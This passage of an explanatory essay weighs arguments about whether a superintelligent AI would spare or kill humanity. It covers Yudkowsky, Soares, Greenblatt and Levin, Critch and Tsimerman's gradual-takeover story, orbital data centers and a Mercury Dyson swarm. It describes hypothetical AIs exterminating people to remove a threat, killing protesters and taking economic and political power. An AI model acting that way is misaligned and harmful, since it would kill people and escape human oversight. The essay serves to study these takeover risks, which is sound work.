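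Readers replied that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, and that sparing the Earth is more like not taking a stranger's belongings than like giving the stranger money. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the size of the solar system would not by itself protect people, but not that AIs would have no wish to keep people alive, which he treats as a separate, longer argument. He and Greenblatt agree that AIs would have to give up very little to spare the Earth, but disagree about whether they would want to.

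In his essay, Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another reason an indifferent AI might kill people. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than guarding against that. Christiano's circle disputes this too. One participant in the discussion calculated that several AI guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources.

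Soares also thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human values in general. He replied to Greenblatt that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, so that the people now alive would not be the best way to satisfy them. For example, an AI that slightly valued human approval might fill a building with simple machines that approved of it all day, and so have no use for actual people.

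Greenblatt answered that a more natural kind of caring is to respect what existing beings want. Most people would not wipe out a peaceful alien species to use its planet for something else, and AIs might pick up a similar attitude from training. Critics objected that humans are a single example, and that minds produced in a different way could have very different values.

Soares's objection is a good reason to doubt the 85 percent figure, because acting on many preferences that involve humans would not keep any humans alive. But it gives no reason to put the chance near zero, and calculating growth rates cannot settle the question.

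### Whether people would fight back

People might try to stop the expansion before they knew what the AIs wanted. The writer John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt's estimates, thinks it unlikely that industrial growth would kill people gradually and by accident. He expects that people facing the prospect of boiling oceans would fight desperately, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care about people just enough to avoid a war of extermination but too little to avoid those deaths.

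Levin compares the possible death toll from superintelligent AI to that of plane crashes. Most plane accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Hospitals, armies and power grids similarly protect people until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He gives only an 8 percent chance that superintelligent AI will kill between 1 and 99 percent of humanity, compared with 29 percent that it will kill everyone or leave only a tiny number alive in something like a zoo. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, far more than the half that Greenblatt expects.

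Growth limits what an attack could achieve. Destroying half of a self-replicating industry sets it back by one doubling, and destroying 99 percent of it sets it back by 6.6 doublings. The 99 percent loss would gain people more than six years if the industry doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every two weeks. To survive, people would have to stop the regrowth or take control of the industry.

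They might also start too late. In the unintentional scenario described by Critch and Tsimerman, people befriend their robots, and some countries grant robots legal rights and let AI systems hold office. Robots then become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Share prices keep rising, but they reflect trade among robots more than human prosperity. There is no moment at which an enemy attacks, and many people accept the harm as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. By the time food runs short and people protest, they have no economic or political power, and the machines kill those who turn to violence.

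The scenario is a story rather than a forecast, and its dates are already too early. It has humanoid robots in common use from 2027, but few of today's humanoid robots do useful work. Still, it shows a weakness in Levin's argument, which assumes that people will recognize a common threat in time to act, but the early years of an industrial explosion would probably look like prosperity. Full automation would also make strikes ineffective, because industry would no longer need human workers.

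Levin's view better fits a sudden seizure of power, while Critch and Tsimerman's scenario fits growth that seems to benefit people for years. In either case, the communities that lost their land early would probably be the first to resist. Their resistance could delay particular projects, but it would protect everyone only if it spread faster than the industry did.

### Computing in orbit

Industry might also move into space before it filled the Earth. The sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, and machines in space can radiate their waste heat without warming the atmosphere.

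Data centers could soon be the first step in moving industry off Earth. Elon Musk wants them in space within two to three years, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). SpaceX's AI1 satellite would be 70 meters across and supply 150 kilowatts of computing power. Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026) reports that orbital computing may arrive by 2027, but Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes its economics as unproven.

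Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) is the most careful assessment of orbital data centers. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, and needs no batteries for the night. Cooling is a smaller problem than many people assume, at 2 to 5 percent of total cost. The main obstacles are launch prices and the difficulty of repairs, since chips that fail in orbit stay broken. Orbital data centers would cost about as much as those on Earth if launch prices fell from around $1,500 per kilogram to $100, which SpaceX's Starship might achieve after about ten reuses.

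Forethought expects a negligible share of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks most of the computing that companies add during the 2030s could go there. These forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy first. After full automation, the shift to orbit could happen much faster.

Even so, it would free little land at first. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data center satellites. At 150 kilowatts each, they would supply 150 GW, less than 1 percent of the world's current energy use. Companies would still make the chips, panels and rockets on Earth, so the mines, smelters and factories would stay where they are.

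Launching heavier industry would take a lot of energy. A Starship burns 4,500 tonnes of methane and oxygen to lift about 150 tonnes. The methane releases roughly 330 megajoules for each kilogram that reaches orbit, more than four times the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminum. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches carry 4 GW of computing into orbit in 2031, which is about 24 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, a satellite would take five months to generate as much energy as the methane used to launch it. An industry that doubled in weeks would need much lighter equipment for the same power, or would have to build most of its equipment from material already in space.

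### Which would fill up first

Industry in space would also start far behind. From 4 GW, it would need about 20 doublings to match the 6 PW that solar panels on all land could supply, while industry on the ground would need 8.4. If both doubled every year, the orbital industry would be producing only about 1.4 TW when panels covered all of the Earth's land. It would have to double about two and a half times as fast to catch up by then.

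Industry on the ground could close the gap by launching far more equipment, but it would first have to grow large, using land and energy on Earth. Industry would probably fill the Earth first unless somebody limited its growth there.

Closing all industry on Earth would delay overall growth less as industry in space grew. If the two were equal in size, the closure would set growth back by one doubling. Once industry in space was 100 times as large, the delay would be only five days at a one-year doubling time, but by then the Earth could already be unlivable.

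Armstrong and Sandberg show how large an industry in space could eventually become. They consider taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, starting with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. Robots would mine material, launch it and turn half of it into solar collectors, which would send back power for more mining. Each batch would take five years to process and put into orbit.

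Growth is fast despite that long delay because sunlight near Mercury is almost seven times as strong as near Earth. In five years, one square meter of collector could supply the energy to launch material for nearly 700 more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

Heat makes that schedule doubtful. Removing half of Mercury in four years would take so much energy that, even if only a tenth as much became heat there, the surface would reach roughly 3,600 K, more than twice the temperature of lava. But AIs would not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule assumes enough material for collectors half a millimeter thick, although they expect the collectors to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Film that thin would need about 1/500 as much metal, not counting supports.

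Moving the industry into space would therefore not keep people safe permanently, because a finished swarm would block the Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap or lit the planet some other way. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the area of the collectors doubles about every seven months on average, so the sun would go from 1 percent dimmer to completely dark in less than four years.
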